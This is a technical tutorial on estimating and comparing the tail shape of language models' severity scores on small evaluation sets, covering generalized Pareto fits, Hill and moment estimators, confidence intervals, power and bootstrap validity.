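# Statistical significance and effect size for differences in tail behaviour between models on small evaluation sets

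## What does it mean for one model to have a heavier tail than another?

Developers and outside testers usually evaluate a language model by scoring its outputs on a fixed set of prompts and averaging the scores. The average describes typical behaviour but describes the worst outputs poorly, and those are often the reason for running a safety evaluation. The tail of a model's scores is the end of the distribution where these worst outputs fall. Comparing the tails of two models involves several questions about how the models differ there.

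Suppose an evaluator has n prompts and collects one output per prompt from each model. Each output gets a severity score, a number that rises as the output gets worse. It might come from a toxicity classifier, or from another language model acting as judge. Two models can then have almost the same average and different worst cases. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three judge models rate eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and combined the ratings for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability into one score. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45. Over the worst 5% of prompts, however, the averages were 3.50 and 3.78, so the model that looked marginally better overall looked worse at the bad end. (The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, and a gap of 0.28 between two averages of 45 scores could well be noise. Abhishek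 and colleagues report that their confidence intervals fail to separate some neighbouring models.)

These figures measure how bad the worst outputs are on average, not how heavy the tail is, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet may or may not have the heavier tail in the statistical sense.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

To analyse a tail, evaluators first choose a threshold u, the score above which an output counts as part of the tail. They often use a quantile such as the 95th percentile, though the choice can affect the conclusion. A score above u is called an exceedance, and k is the number of exceedances among the n outputs. Evaluators then model the excess y, the amount by which an exceedance is above u.

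Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, supplies the model. Under mild conditions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a single two-parameter family, the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), whatever the scores look like lower down. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give its standard form, from which the chance that an excess is larger than y is

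P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0, and exp(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The scale parameter σ stretches or shrinks the excesses. The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how fast the tail thins out. With σ fixed at 1, the chance that an exceedance passes the threshold by more than y is:

| Excess y | ξ = −0.25 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 14% | 20% |
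| 3 | 0.39% | 5.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.67% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0045% | 0.67% |

When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ, which is 4 in the left-hand column. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential, so each further unit of severity multiplies the chance by the same factor, here about 0.37. When ξ is positive, that factor rises towards 1 as severity grows. In the right-hand column, going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 2 cuts the chance by about half, but going from 9 to 10 cuts it by only a quarter. Statisticians call a tail heavy when ξ is above zero. In the strict sense, one model has a heavier tail than another when its ξ is larger, even if both tails are light.

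### Rate, magnitude and shape

The GPD describes only outputs that have already passed the threshold. To get the chance that any given output scores above some high level x, one multiplies by the chance of passing the threshold at all, as in *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026):

P(score > x) ≈ P(score > u) × P(excess > x − u).

The factor P(score > u) is the exceedance rate. *Robust Modeling of Extremes in the Presence of Inliers* (2026) treats it as a separate parameter, the "tail fraction", and estimates it by k/n, the share of scores above the threshold. A higher exceedance rate means only that bad outputs are more frequent. Comparing rates makes sense only if both models have the same threshold. If the evaluator sets each model's threshold at that model's own 95th percentile, both rates are 5% by construction.

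Tail magnitude is the average score among a given fraction of the worst-scoring outputs. Abhishek and colleagues report it for the worst 5%. It is also called TVaR or CVaR (tail or conditional value at risk), terms from finance. Zhou (2026) states in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that it measures magnitude, not shape, and that two models could in principle have the same average score and tail magnitude but different ξ.

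Rate and magnitude can also change while the shape stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that safety training which lowers every score by the same factor does not change the shape of the tail. If training halves every score, fewer outputs pass a fixed threshold and the average score of the worst tenth halves, but ξ does not change.

A pair of toy models shows the opposite case. Let models A and B have identical distributions of scores up to a common threshold u, with 5% of outputs above it. Above u, model A has ξ = 0 and σ = 1, while model B has ξ = 0.25 and σ = 0.75. The average excess under a GPD is σ/(1 − ξ), provided ξ is below 1, and that comes to exactly 1 for both. So the two models have the same exceedance rate, the same average over their worst 5% of outputs (u + 1), and the same average overall. Their tails look like this:

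| Score above | Model A (ξ = 0) | Model B (ξ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 output in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| u + 1 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 63 |
| u + 2 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 154 |
| u + 3 | 1 in 402 | 1 in 320 |
| u + 5 | 1 in 2,970 | 1 in 1,010 |
| u + 10 | 1 in 441,000 | 1 in 7,050 |

Just above the threshold, model B fails slightly less often than model A. The order reverses between u + 2 and u + 3, and by u + 10 model B's failures are about 62 times as frequent as model A's. Almost none of this would be visible in a test of 1,000 prompts, where the expected number of outputs above u + 3 is 2.5 for model A and 3.1 for model B.

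The two models have the same average magnitude over the worst 5% of outputs, but not further out. Over the worst 1%, model A averages u + 2.61 and model B averages u + 2.98. This follows from a property that Belzile and Davison call threshold stability. If the excesses over u follow a GPD, then so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Model A's average excess stays at 1 however high the threshold goes, while model B's grows by a third of a unit for every unit the threshold rises. Shape is in effect the rate at which magnitude worsens further into the tail, so a difference in ξ will eventually appear as a difference in magnitude, given enough data that far out.

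### Why anyone wants the shape

Evaluators rarely have that much data. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test on a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

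Anyone who wants to know about those hundred has to extrapolate, which is the usual purpose of fitting a GPD. Rainfall analysts do the same when they estimate a flood worse than any on record. The further the extrapolation reaches, the more the answer depends on ξ. An analyst who had the correct rate and average excess for model B but assumed an exponential tail would forecast one output in 441,000 above u + 10, when the true figure is one in 7,050. Jones and colleagues forecast by extending a straight line through the highest scores on a transformed scale, which amounts to assuming an exponential tail on that scale. Schwarzer and Niekum show that such a line under-predicts when the real tail is heavier. Zhou mentions another reason to care about tail heaviness, a 2024 theorem by Kwa and colleagues that links the danger of over-optimizing a reward model to how heavy the tail of its errors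 is.

Few scores in a small evaluation set provide information about the shape of the tail. A set of 1,000 prompts leaves 50 exceedances above the 95th percentile and 10 above the 99th. All 1,000 scores contribute to an estimate of the average, so its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is only about 3% of the spread of the scores. An estimate of the shape above the 95th percentile relies on the 50 exceedances, and the other 950 scores only locate the threshold. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 exceedances for fitting a GPD, which rules out the 99th percentile here. Jones and colleagues, who fit their line to the ten highest scores, warn that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular evaluation set. More prompts would help, but 1,000 exceedances above the 95th percentile would take 20,000 prompts, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language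 models in healthcare* (2026) lists available cases, time, funding and the need for human review as the usual obstacles.

### Effect size, confidence interval, p-value and power

An evaluation is an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of a quantity the evaluator cannot observe directly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) makes this point about ordinary accuracy scores and offers software that reports a comparison in one line, for example a difference of 3.1 points, a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.0, a p-value of 0.002 and 1,319 test items. A claim about tail shape needs the same four quantities.

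An evaluator might run models A and B on 1,000 prompts each, fit a GPD to each set of 50 exceedances, and by luck estimate both shapes exactly right: 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The evaluator would not know that the estimates were exact. Belzile and Davison give a large-sample formula for the standard error of a shape estimate, which is about (1 + ξ)/√k. The standard error is then 0.14 for model A, 0.18 for model B, and 0.23 for the difference between them if the two samples are independent. The formula can be poor with so few exceedances, so figures based on it are rough.

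The effect size, here a difference of 0.25 in ξ, is the quantity of interest. Whether the data can distinguish it from zero is a separate question. With twenty million exceedances from each model, a difference of 0.001 would usually be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read such results, repeats the American Statistical Association's warning that significance is not the same as practical importance. An evaluator can avoid confusing the two by choosing a minimum effect size, the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the data.

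A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the toy pair, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.69. The 95% is the coverage of the procedure: if many evaluators repeated the study in the same way, and the assumptions behind the calculation held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that any single interval either contains the true value or does not. The toy pair's interval does contain it, but it also contains zero and differences more than twice as large as the true one, so the evaluator has learned very little.

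Greenland and colleagues define the p-value as the probability that the test statistic (here the estimated difference divided by its standard error) would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the analysis were correct, including the assumption of no difference. For the toy pair it is about 0.27, far above the customary cut-off of 0.05. People often read such a number as a 27% chance that the models are the same, or as evidence that they are. Both readings are wrong, since the toy pair's shapes differ by construction. Showing that two tails are practically the same takes an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a stated tolerance. A small p-value can also occur without any difference in shape, because the analysis assumes that the GPD fits above u and that the evaluator did not pick u after looking at the results, and either assumption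 may fail.

Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With 50 exceedances per model and a true difference of 0.25, the power is about 20%, so roughly four in five evaluations would miss the difference. At u + 10, that is the difference between one failure in 441,000 outputs and one in 7,050. The evaluations that did detect it would overestimate it, because with a standard error of 0.23 an estimated difference has to reach about 0.44 to be significant.

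## How precisely can a few extreme scores fix the shape?

The standard errors in the toy comparison of models A and B came from a formula for maximum likelihood, which is one of several ways to estimate the shape. With 50 exceedances per model, the choice of estimator and the method for turning the estimate into an interval both matter a good deal.

### Three estimators

An analyst who uses maximum likelihood looks for the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. For excesses y₁, …, y_k, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

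ℓ(ξ, σ) = −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × [log(1 + ξy₁/σ) + … + log(1 + ξy_k/σ)].

A trick that Belzile and Davison credit to R. L. Smith reduces this search from two parameters to one. If θ = ξ/σ, the best ξ for any given θ is the average of log(1 + θy) over the k excesses, so a program only has to search over θ.

Maximum likelihood works for heavy, exponential and moderately bounded tails alike, which is useful because the analyst rarely knows the sign of ξ in advance. It runs into trouble when the tail is very short. As θ approaches −1 divided by the largest excess, the likelihood rises to infinity. That limit corresponds to a distribution that stops exactly at the worst observed score, so the program has to settle for a local peak, and some samples have none. Nagatsuka and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Efficient likelihood-based inference for the generalized Pareto distribution*, note that the estimates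 do not exist for ξ below −1 and that the usual normal approximation needs ξ above −1/2. (Scores spread evenly up to a hard ceiling have ξ = −1.)

The Hill estimator is the average log ratio of the k largest scores to the next largest. If that next largest score is the threshold u, each log ratio equals log(1 + y/u), so the estimator is the same average as before, with θ fixed at 1/u instead of searched for. Fixing θ at 1/u assumes that σ = ξu, which is true of a pure Pareto tail, where the chance of a score above x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ). The scores used must all be positive, and the estimate is then positive whatever the shape of the real tail.

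It also matters where zero is on the scoring scale. Adding 10 to every score leaves the GPD shape unchanged but changes every log ratio. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Time Varying Extremes*, point out that the Pareto assumption can therefore be arbitrarily wrong even when the GPD fits perfectly. Models A and B, which have the same average excess, show how much damage this can do. With unlimited data above a fixed threshold, the Hill estimates would settle at these values:

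| Threshold u | Model A (true ξ = 0) | Model B (true ξ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.089 |

The estimator is right about model B at u = 3, because σ happens to equal ξu there. It is wrong everywhere else, and in every row it puts the two models in the wrong order. The logarithm discounts large excesses, so when two tails have the same average excess over any common threshold, the more spread-out one gets the lower Hill value. A much higher threshold would correct the order, but a test of 1,000 prompts has no scores that high.

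Probability-weighted moments are simpler than their name. Take the average excess, and call it m. Then take every pair of excesses, average the gap between the two members of a pair, and halve the result to get g. For a GPD, m/g equals 2 − ξ, so the estimate is

ξ = 2 − m/g.

The estimate is zero for an exponential tail, where m = 2g, and positive when the gaps are large relative to the average. The method requires ξ below 1 for the average excess to be finite, and ordinary standard errors require ξ below 1/2 for the variance to be finite. Belzile and Davison say the method behaves well in small samples. In large samples from an exponential tail, its standard error is about 15% larger than that of maximum likelihood. On a long series of summer rainfall totals from Padua, Belzile and Davison found that the two methods gave nearly identical results, while the Hill estimator led to very large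 rainfall forecasts as they lowered the threshold.

This estimate can depend heavily on a single output. For 50 excesses spaced as an exponential tail would space them on average, with a mean of 1 and a largest value of 4.5, the estimate of ξ is exactly 0. Doubling the largest excess and leaving the other 49 unchanged raises it to 0.15. With 20 excesses, the same change raises it from 0 to 0.26, slightly more than the true difference between models A and B.

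*Tail inference using extreme U-statistics* (Oorschot, Segers and Zhou, 2022) proposes another estimator, which is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the scores and performs about as well as maximum likelihood. But it breaks down when scores tie, which will happen often if a judge gives whole-number ratings. For most evaluations, maximum likelihood seems the sensible default, with probability-weighted moments as a check. The Hill estimator is appropriate only when there is a specific reason to believe the scores have a Pareto tail measured from the scale's own zero.

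### Standard errors

In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for maximum likelihood and ξ/√k for the Hill estimator. The second column below gives the number of prompts that would yield k scores above the 95th percentile.

| k | Prompts | Max. likelihood, ξ = 0 | Max. likelihood, ξ = 0.25 | Max. likelihood, ξ = 0.5 | Hill, ξ = 0.25 | Hill, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
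| 20 | 400 | 0.224 | 0.280 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.212 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 1,500 | 30,000 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

With 50 exceedances from an exponential tail, the 95% maximum-likelihood interval for the shape extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0, the interval includes shapes ranging from a tail with a hard upper limit to one somewhat heavier than model B's. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 1,500 exceedances, or 30,000 prompts.

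The standard errors in the Hill columns are much smaller. At ξ = 0.25 the standard error is a fifth as large, a reduction that would otherwise require 25 times as many exceedances. But the extra precision comes from the assumption about σ, and the standard error doesn't account for any error in that assumption. For model A, whose true shape is 0, an evaluator with 50 exceedances over a threshold of 3 would typically report a shape of 0.26 with a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.33.

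### Bias and lopsided errors

The maximum likelihood figures are themselves optimistic when k is small. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated 13,000 samples of 20, 30, 40 and 50 excesses from exact GPDs and compared the estimated shape with the true one. The estimates had a strong tendency to be too low. As the samples grew, the median and lower quartile of the errors rose towards zero, while the upper quartile hardly moved. So small samples tend to make a tail look lighter than it is, and sometimes far lighter. The estimate of σ tends to be too high, which partly offsets this near the threshold, but forecasts far into the tail are still too low.

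For an exponential tail, the leading term of the bias in ξ is −3/k, which is −0.15 with 20 exceedances and −0.06 with 50. Most of this bias cancels when two models have the same k. For models A and B with 50 exceedances each, the biases are about −0.06 and −0.05. The bias does not cancel when the models share a threshold and one passes it more often. If both tails are exponential but one model has 20 exceedances and the other 100, the expected estimates are roughly −0.15 and −0.03. The model that fails more often then appears heavier-tailed by about 0.12, even though the tails have the same shape. In a single comparison, noise would usually hide a gap of that size, but in a ranking of many models the bias would consistently act in the same direction. Formulas exist to subtract the leading term, but they diverge as ξ falls towards −1/3.

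Another problem with the normal approximation is that its standard error, (1 + ξ)/√k, depends on the unknown ξ, so an analyst has to substitute the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the calculated standard error is too small, and the interval is misplaced and too short. If the estimate is too high, the interval is too long and probably still contains the true value. Belzile and Davison warn that symmetric intervals can be "appallingly bad" for the related task of estimating extreme quantiles, and prefer intervals based on the likelihood itself.

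### Wald, score and likelihood-ratio intervals

The Hill estimator allows an exact look at this problem, because for a pure Pareto tail the distribution of the estimate is known. Haeusler and Segers (2007), in *Assessing confidence intervals for the tail index by Edgeworth expansions*, compared several ways to build an interval from a Hill estimate H. For 95% coverage, with z = 1.96:

- The Wald interval is the textbook one, H plus or minus z standard errors. It runs from H(1 − z/√k) to H(1 + z/√k).
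- The score interval uses the standard error at each candidate value of ξ instead of at the estimate. It runs from H/(1 + z/√k) to H/(1 − z/√k).
- The likelihood-ratio interval contains every ξ for which 2k[H/ξ − 1 − log(H/ξ)] is below z².

With k = 50 and H = 0.25, the three intervals are 0.181–0.319, 0.196–0.346 and 0.192–0.334. The Wald interval is symmetric around H, while the other two extend further above H than below it.

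Haeusler and Segers derived a correction to the nominal coverage that shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of exceedances. At the 95% level, their formula gives coverage of about 0.95 − 0.50/k for the Wald interval, 0.95 + 0.06/k for the score interval and 0.95 − 0.02/k for the likelihood-ratio interval. With 20 exceedances, the Wald interval therefore contains the true shape 92.5% of the time, and the likelihood-ratio interval 94.9%. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by 1 + 1/(6k) removes that small remaining error.

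The Wald interval's coverage falls short by 2.5 points, and its misses are very uneven. For a pure Pareto tail and k = 20, the interval lies entirely below the true shape in about 7.3% of samples and entirely above it in about 0.2%, when each figure should be 2.5%. It therefore understates how heavy the tail is too often, which is the worse error for someone worried about heavy tails. The likelihood-ratio interval takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to use the Wald one.

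All of these figures assume that the tail above the threshold is close enough to Pareto for bias to be negligible. When Haeusler and Segers simulated 100,000 samples of 500 observations from an exact Pareto distribution, the formula matched the simulations at every k. For distributions that only approach Pareto in the far tail, the formula failed once k was large enough to include less extreme observations. None of the three intervals corrects for this bias. If the bias is as large as one standard error, a 95% interval covers the true value only about 83% of the time. Because the standard error shrinks as k grows but this kind of bias does not, more data above a badly chosen threshold can lower the coverage.

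Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, tested nominal 95% Wald intervals on samples of 250, 500 and 1,000, using an established automatic rule to choose k. The intervals contained the true shape between 51% and 92% of the time, depending on the distribution, with the 92% coming from exact Pareto data. In one case with a moderate departure from Pareto and ξ = 0.5, coverage fell from 70% with 250 observations to 55% with 1,000.

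Tang, Wang and Li (2025), in *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index*, still name the lack of accurate finite-sample intervals as one of the field's two main challenges, alongside the choice of threshold. They propose generating synthetic exceedances from the fitted tail, recomputing the Hill estimate on each synthetic set, and using the spread of the errors in place of the normal curve. This method is closely related to the bootstrap.

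### Treating k as fixed

Standard theory justifies all these intervals by assuming that k grows without limit while remaining a shrinking fraction of n. That does not describe an evaluation with 1,000 prompts, where a large k includes scores that are not extreme and a small k gives too few scores for a normal approximation. Müller and Wang (2017), in *Fixed-k Asymptotic Inference About Tail Properties*, instead keep k fixed at a number such as 20 as n grows, and require extreme value theory to hold only for the k largest observations.

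Extreme value theory supplies an approximate joint distribution for those k scores, with three unknowns: a location, a scale and the shape. Nothing averages out as n grows, so no method can pin the shape down exactly even in the limit. What remains is an ordinary small-sample problem with k numbers from a known family. Müller and Watson describe how to solve it for ξ:

1. Choose a candidate value for ξ.
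2. Compute how much better the k scores fit when ξ is free than when it equals the candidate, using the log-likelihood.
3. Simulate many sets of k extremes with the candidate ξ, and find the improvement in fit that only 5% of them exceed by chance. Location and scale do not affect this cut-off.
4. Keep the candidate if the observed improvement is below the cut-off, and repeat for other values. The values kept form the 95% interval.

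The analyst never uses a normal approximation, and the GPD only has to fit a small part of the distribution. With 1,000 outputs and k = 30, it has to fit roughly the worst 4%, because the 30th largest score marks off about the worst 3% and its exact position varies from sample to sample.

Müller and Wang built their original intervals for high quantiles and tail averages, not for ξ. They report excellent coverage in small-sample simulations and illustrate the method with data on hurricanes in the mainland United States. For the shape itself, Müller and Watson offer more to look at. They applied a version of the procedure to US weather disasters that each caused more than a billion dollars of damage, using 522 months of records, and got a 95% interval for ξ of 0.66 to 1.06. Even with decades of data on a very heavy tail, the interval is 0.4 wide. They also tested the extra assumption behind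 the Hill estimator, and rejected it both for these damages and for large stock market returns. (It survived for the sizes of the largest US cities and firms.)

The fixed-k approach gives an interval whose stated coverage is believable at small k. It cannot make the interval short, because it adds no information to the k scores. The analyst also still has to choose k. According to Müller and Watson, the earlier paper proved that no rule can safely choose k from the data, because any rule that correctly uses more and more observations when the data are Pareto will be arbitrarily misleading for some other population. They suggest reporting results for a range of k.

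### What no sample can settle

Suppose a model's severity scores have an exponential tail, so ξ = 0. Now suppose we keep the distribution the same up to the level that one output in a million exceeds, and replace everything above that level with a GPD tail of shape 2. The limiting shape, which is what ξ means in extreme value theory, is now 2. The same kind of change could have made it −1 or 50.

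In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the chance that at least one comes from the altered region is about 0.1%. Otherwise the sample can't distinguish the two versions, so the probability that an estimator or test gives any particular result can differ between them by at most 0.001. Suppose a procedure produced intervals that contained the limiting shape at least 95% of the time for every possible distribution. Its intervals would contain 2 at least 95% of the time for the altered version, and therefore at least 94.9% of the time for the original, where the correct value is 0. The same argument applies to −1, 50 and every other value, so an interval with guaranteed coverage would be too wide to be useful.

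Using more prompts does not solve this problem, because with a million prompts one can make the same change at the one-in-a-billion level. The altered region also matters in practice, since at ChatGPT's volume of messages, about 2,500 outputs a day would pass a one-in-a-million level.

An analyst can estimate only the effective shape, the ξ of the GPD that fits best over the range where there are scores. Extreme value theorists call this the penultimate approximation, and Belzile and Davison explain that maximum likelihood estimates tend to be closer to it than to the limiting shape. The two can differ a lot. For normally distributed scores, the limiting shape is 0, but the effective shape is about −0.20 at the 95th percentile, −0.13 at the 99th, and still −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level.

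For many purposes the effective shape is the more useful number, since a deployed model answers a finite number of queries, but extrapolating from it can mislead. A GPD matched to the normal distribution at its 95th percentile has an upper limit about 4.04 standard deviations above the mean. It gives worse scores zero probability, although under the normal distribution about one output in 37,000 would be worse.

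With 1,000 prompts, the largest score is around the one-in-1,000 level. A shape fitted above the 95th percentile describes how the tail thins between one output in 20 and roughly one in 1,000. To say anything about one output in 100,000, the analyst has to assume that the tail keeps thinning in at least roughly the same way. The observed data cannot confirm this regularity assumption.

An analyst can at least put a number on the assumption. Sasaki and Wang consider tails that depart from Pareto by no more than a stated limit. They prove that if an interval has correct coverage for all such tails, its average length must be at least some fixed fraction of the largest bias that the permitted departures can cause. Their "honest" intervals add this worst-case bias to both ends. As a rule of thumb, they allow a bias of up to 10% of ξ. In their simulations, this brought coverage to between 86%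 and 99%, and the intervals were often around twice as long as the Wald ones. The 10% is a judgement, and their theorem implies that some such judgement is unavoidable, but a reader who thinks 30% is more plausible can use that instead.

An unexamined assumption of this kind can make estimates badly wrong. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan coastal state of Vargas, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison recount that an extreme value fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of roughly 18 million years. More sophisticated models of the same rainfall gave much more reasonable estimates.

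## When can bootstrap intervals for the shape be trusted?

The standard errors and likelihood-ratio intervals above treat the exceedances as independent draws from one distribution. Evaluations often violate this assumption, because two models usually answer the same prompts and an evaluator may collect several outputs per prompt. The bootstrap estimates sampling error by resampling the data with replacement and recomputing the estimate each time. It can account for shared prompts and repeated outputs, and it needs no formula for the standard error, but it has a well-known problem with extreme values.

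### The percentile bootstrap

An evaluator with n scored outputs can get a 95% interval for ξ as follows:

1. Choose a threshold and estimate ξ from the exceedances.
2. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Find the exceedances in this resample and estimate ξ from them by the same method.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
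5. Sort the resampled estimates. The interval runs from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile.

To compare two models, the evaluator calculates the difference between their shape estimates in each resample and takes the percentiles of those differences. Caires (2007), in *Extreme wave statistics*, tried 200, 1,000 and 5,000 resamples and found that coverage hardly changed. Extra resamples reduce only the noise from resampling.

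Step 2 redraws all the scores, but an evaluator could instead redraw only the exceedances. De Haan and Zhou (2021), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, redraw the whole sample because redrawing only the exceedances does not seem to randomize the data enough. With 1,000 scores and a threshold fixed at the observed 95th percentile, redrawing all the scores gives between about 36 and 64 exceedances in most resamples, while redrawing only the exceedances always gives 50.

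Step 3 does not specify whether the threshold stays fixed or is recomputed in each resample. The resampling should copy the original analysis. If the threshold is a meaningful score, such as the point at which an output counts as dangerous under a judge's rubric, it should stay fixed. If it is each model's own 95th percentile, the evaluator should recompute it in every resample. For the shape alone, the choice matters little in large samples, since Belzile and Davison report that the maximum likelihood estimate has the same large-sample variance either way. It matters more for quantities that also depend on the exceedance rate, such as the score that one output in 10,000 exceeds.

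When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should resample prompts and keep the two models' scores on each prompt together. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends paired comparisons because they cancel noise that the models share. Pairing usually helps less for tail shapes than for averages, because only prompts on which both models exceed their thresholds contribute to the gain. Suppose each model has 50 exceedances, 25 of them on the same prompts, and on those prompts the two models' contributions to their shape estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The shape estimates then have a correlation of about 0.25, and the standard error of the difference falls by 13%.

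Sampling several outputs per prompt has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. An evaluation with 200 prompts and five outputs per prompt might have 50 exceedances that all come from ten prompts. If the model gives nearly the same answer to a given prompt every time, there are effectively only ten independent exceedances. An evaluator who redraws single outputs will then report a standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Redrawing 200 whole prompts, each with all five outputs, avoids this error.

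### Why the bootstrap fails for the maximum

Each of the n draws in a resample misses the largest observed score with probability 1 − 1/n. The chance that the resample contains it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is 0.642 for n = 20 and 0.632 for n = 1,000, and approaches 1 − 1/e = 0.632. So in about 63% of resamples, the maximum is exactly the observed maximum. In about 23% it is the second-largest score, and it is never higher than the observed maximum. If scores are continuous, a fresh set of prompts would almost never reproduce the old maximum exactly, and about half the time it would exceed it. The bootstrap distribution of the maximum is therefore wrong at every sample size, and collecting more data does not help.

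Drawing fewer scores in each resample helps, a method called the m-out-of-n bootstrap. If each resample contains only 50 scores drawn from 1,000, the chance that it includes the observed maximum is about 5%, and the resampled maxima spread over many different values. For the maximum, the method gives the right answer in the limit if the resample size m grows with the number of scores n while m/n shrinks to zero.

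### Why the shape can fare better

The shape estimate depends on all the exceedances, so the largest one matters less as k grows. The table below shows how much the estimate changes when the largest excess is left out and when it appears twice, with the standard error for comparison. It uses the same kind of idealized exponential sample as the earlier example of probability-weighted moments, for which the estimate of ξ is 0.

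| k | Largest excess missing | Largest excess twice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.14 | +0.05 | 0.26 |
| 100 | −0.05 | +0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | −0.009 | +0.009 | 0.037 |

With 20 exceedances, leaving the largest one out of a resample lowers the shape estimate by almost three times as much as adding an extra copy raises it. The largest exceedance is missing from 37% of resamples and repeated in 26%, so resampled tails tend to look too light. Caires quotes a warning by Coles and Simiu about the same tendency. With 1,000 exceedances, the two effects are nearly equal and small relative to the standard error.

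De Haan and Zhou turn this intuition into a proof. Leaving out terms that vanish in large samples, the original estimate and a resampled estimate are

estimate = ξ + e + b

resampled estimate = ξ + e + b + e*

where e is the sampling error of the original data, b is the bias that arises because the tail above the threshold is not exactly a GPD, and e* is the error that the resampling adds. As de Haan and Zhou show, e* is independent of e and has the same distribution in large samples. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves e*, so the spread of the resampled estimates around the original one matches the spread of the original estimate over repeated studies.

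The theorem covers the probability-weighted-moment estimator. It requires that the number of exceedances k grow while becoming a vanishing fraction of n, that ξ be below 1/2, and that b shrink faster than the sampling error. If b is about as large as the sampling error, the bootstrap still gives the right standard error, but an interval built from it has the wrong centre. According to de Haan and Zhou, similar results hold for maximum likelihood.

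A simulation checked the theorem on Pareto data with ξ = 0.2, n = 10,000 and k = 1,000. A statistical test found no significant difference between 100 real estimation errors and 100 bootstrap errors (p = 0.58), though a test on so few values could miss a moderate difference. With n = 2,000 and k between 100 and 500, the bootstrap standard deviation was close to the true one for both Pareto and normal scores. These results are encouraging for k of 100 or more, but a roughly correct standard deviation does not guarantee that the intervals have correct coverage.

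### Intermediate quantiles and block maxima

An earlier result seems to conflict with this theorem. *On bootstrap sample size in extreme value theory* (Geluk and de Haan, 2002) shows that the resample size must be of smaller order than n even for an intermediate quantile, such as the k-th highest score when k grows more slowly than n. Shape estimates are functions of such quantiles.

The two results probably differ because the bootstrap error is measured from different starting points. A resampled quantile, like a resampled shape, contains both the original sampling error e and the resampling error e*. If the error is measured from the true quantile, both count, so a full-size resample gives twice the correct variance. With resamples a tenth of the size, e* has ten times the variance of e, and the total is only 10% too large. If the error is measured from the observed quantile, e cancels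 and full-size resamples work. The procedure for ξ uses the observed estimate as its starting point, so it does not need smaller resamples.

Smaller resamples would also be awkward in practice. Drawing 200 of 1,000 prompts leaves about ten exceedances above the 95th percentile, half of Belzile and Davison's suggested minimum. The evaluator would then have to multiply the spread of these very noisy estimates by √(200/1,000) to match the full sample. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) prove that the method works for a fixed quantile under mild conditions, but that result does not carry over to a shape estimated from the few largest scores.

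De Haan and Zhou also study block maxima, where the analyst divides the data into blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. An evaluator does something similar by sampling 50 outputs per prompt and recording the worst. Redrawing individual observations and rebuilding the blocks fails because the original estimate depends partly on which observations happened to share a block. The resampled estimates have the right spread but are centred on the wrong value. Bücher and Staud (2025) prove in *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* that redrawing the block maxima themselves is consistent. For worst-of-50 scores, the evaluator should therefore redraw the worst scores, one per prompt, rather than the 50 outputs behind each.

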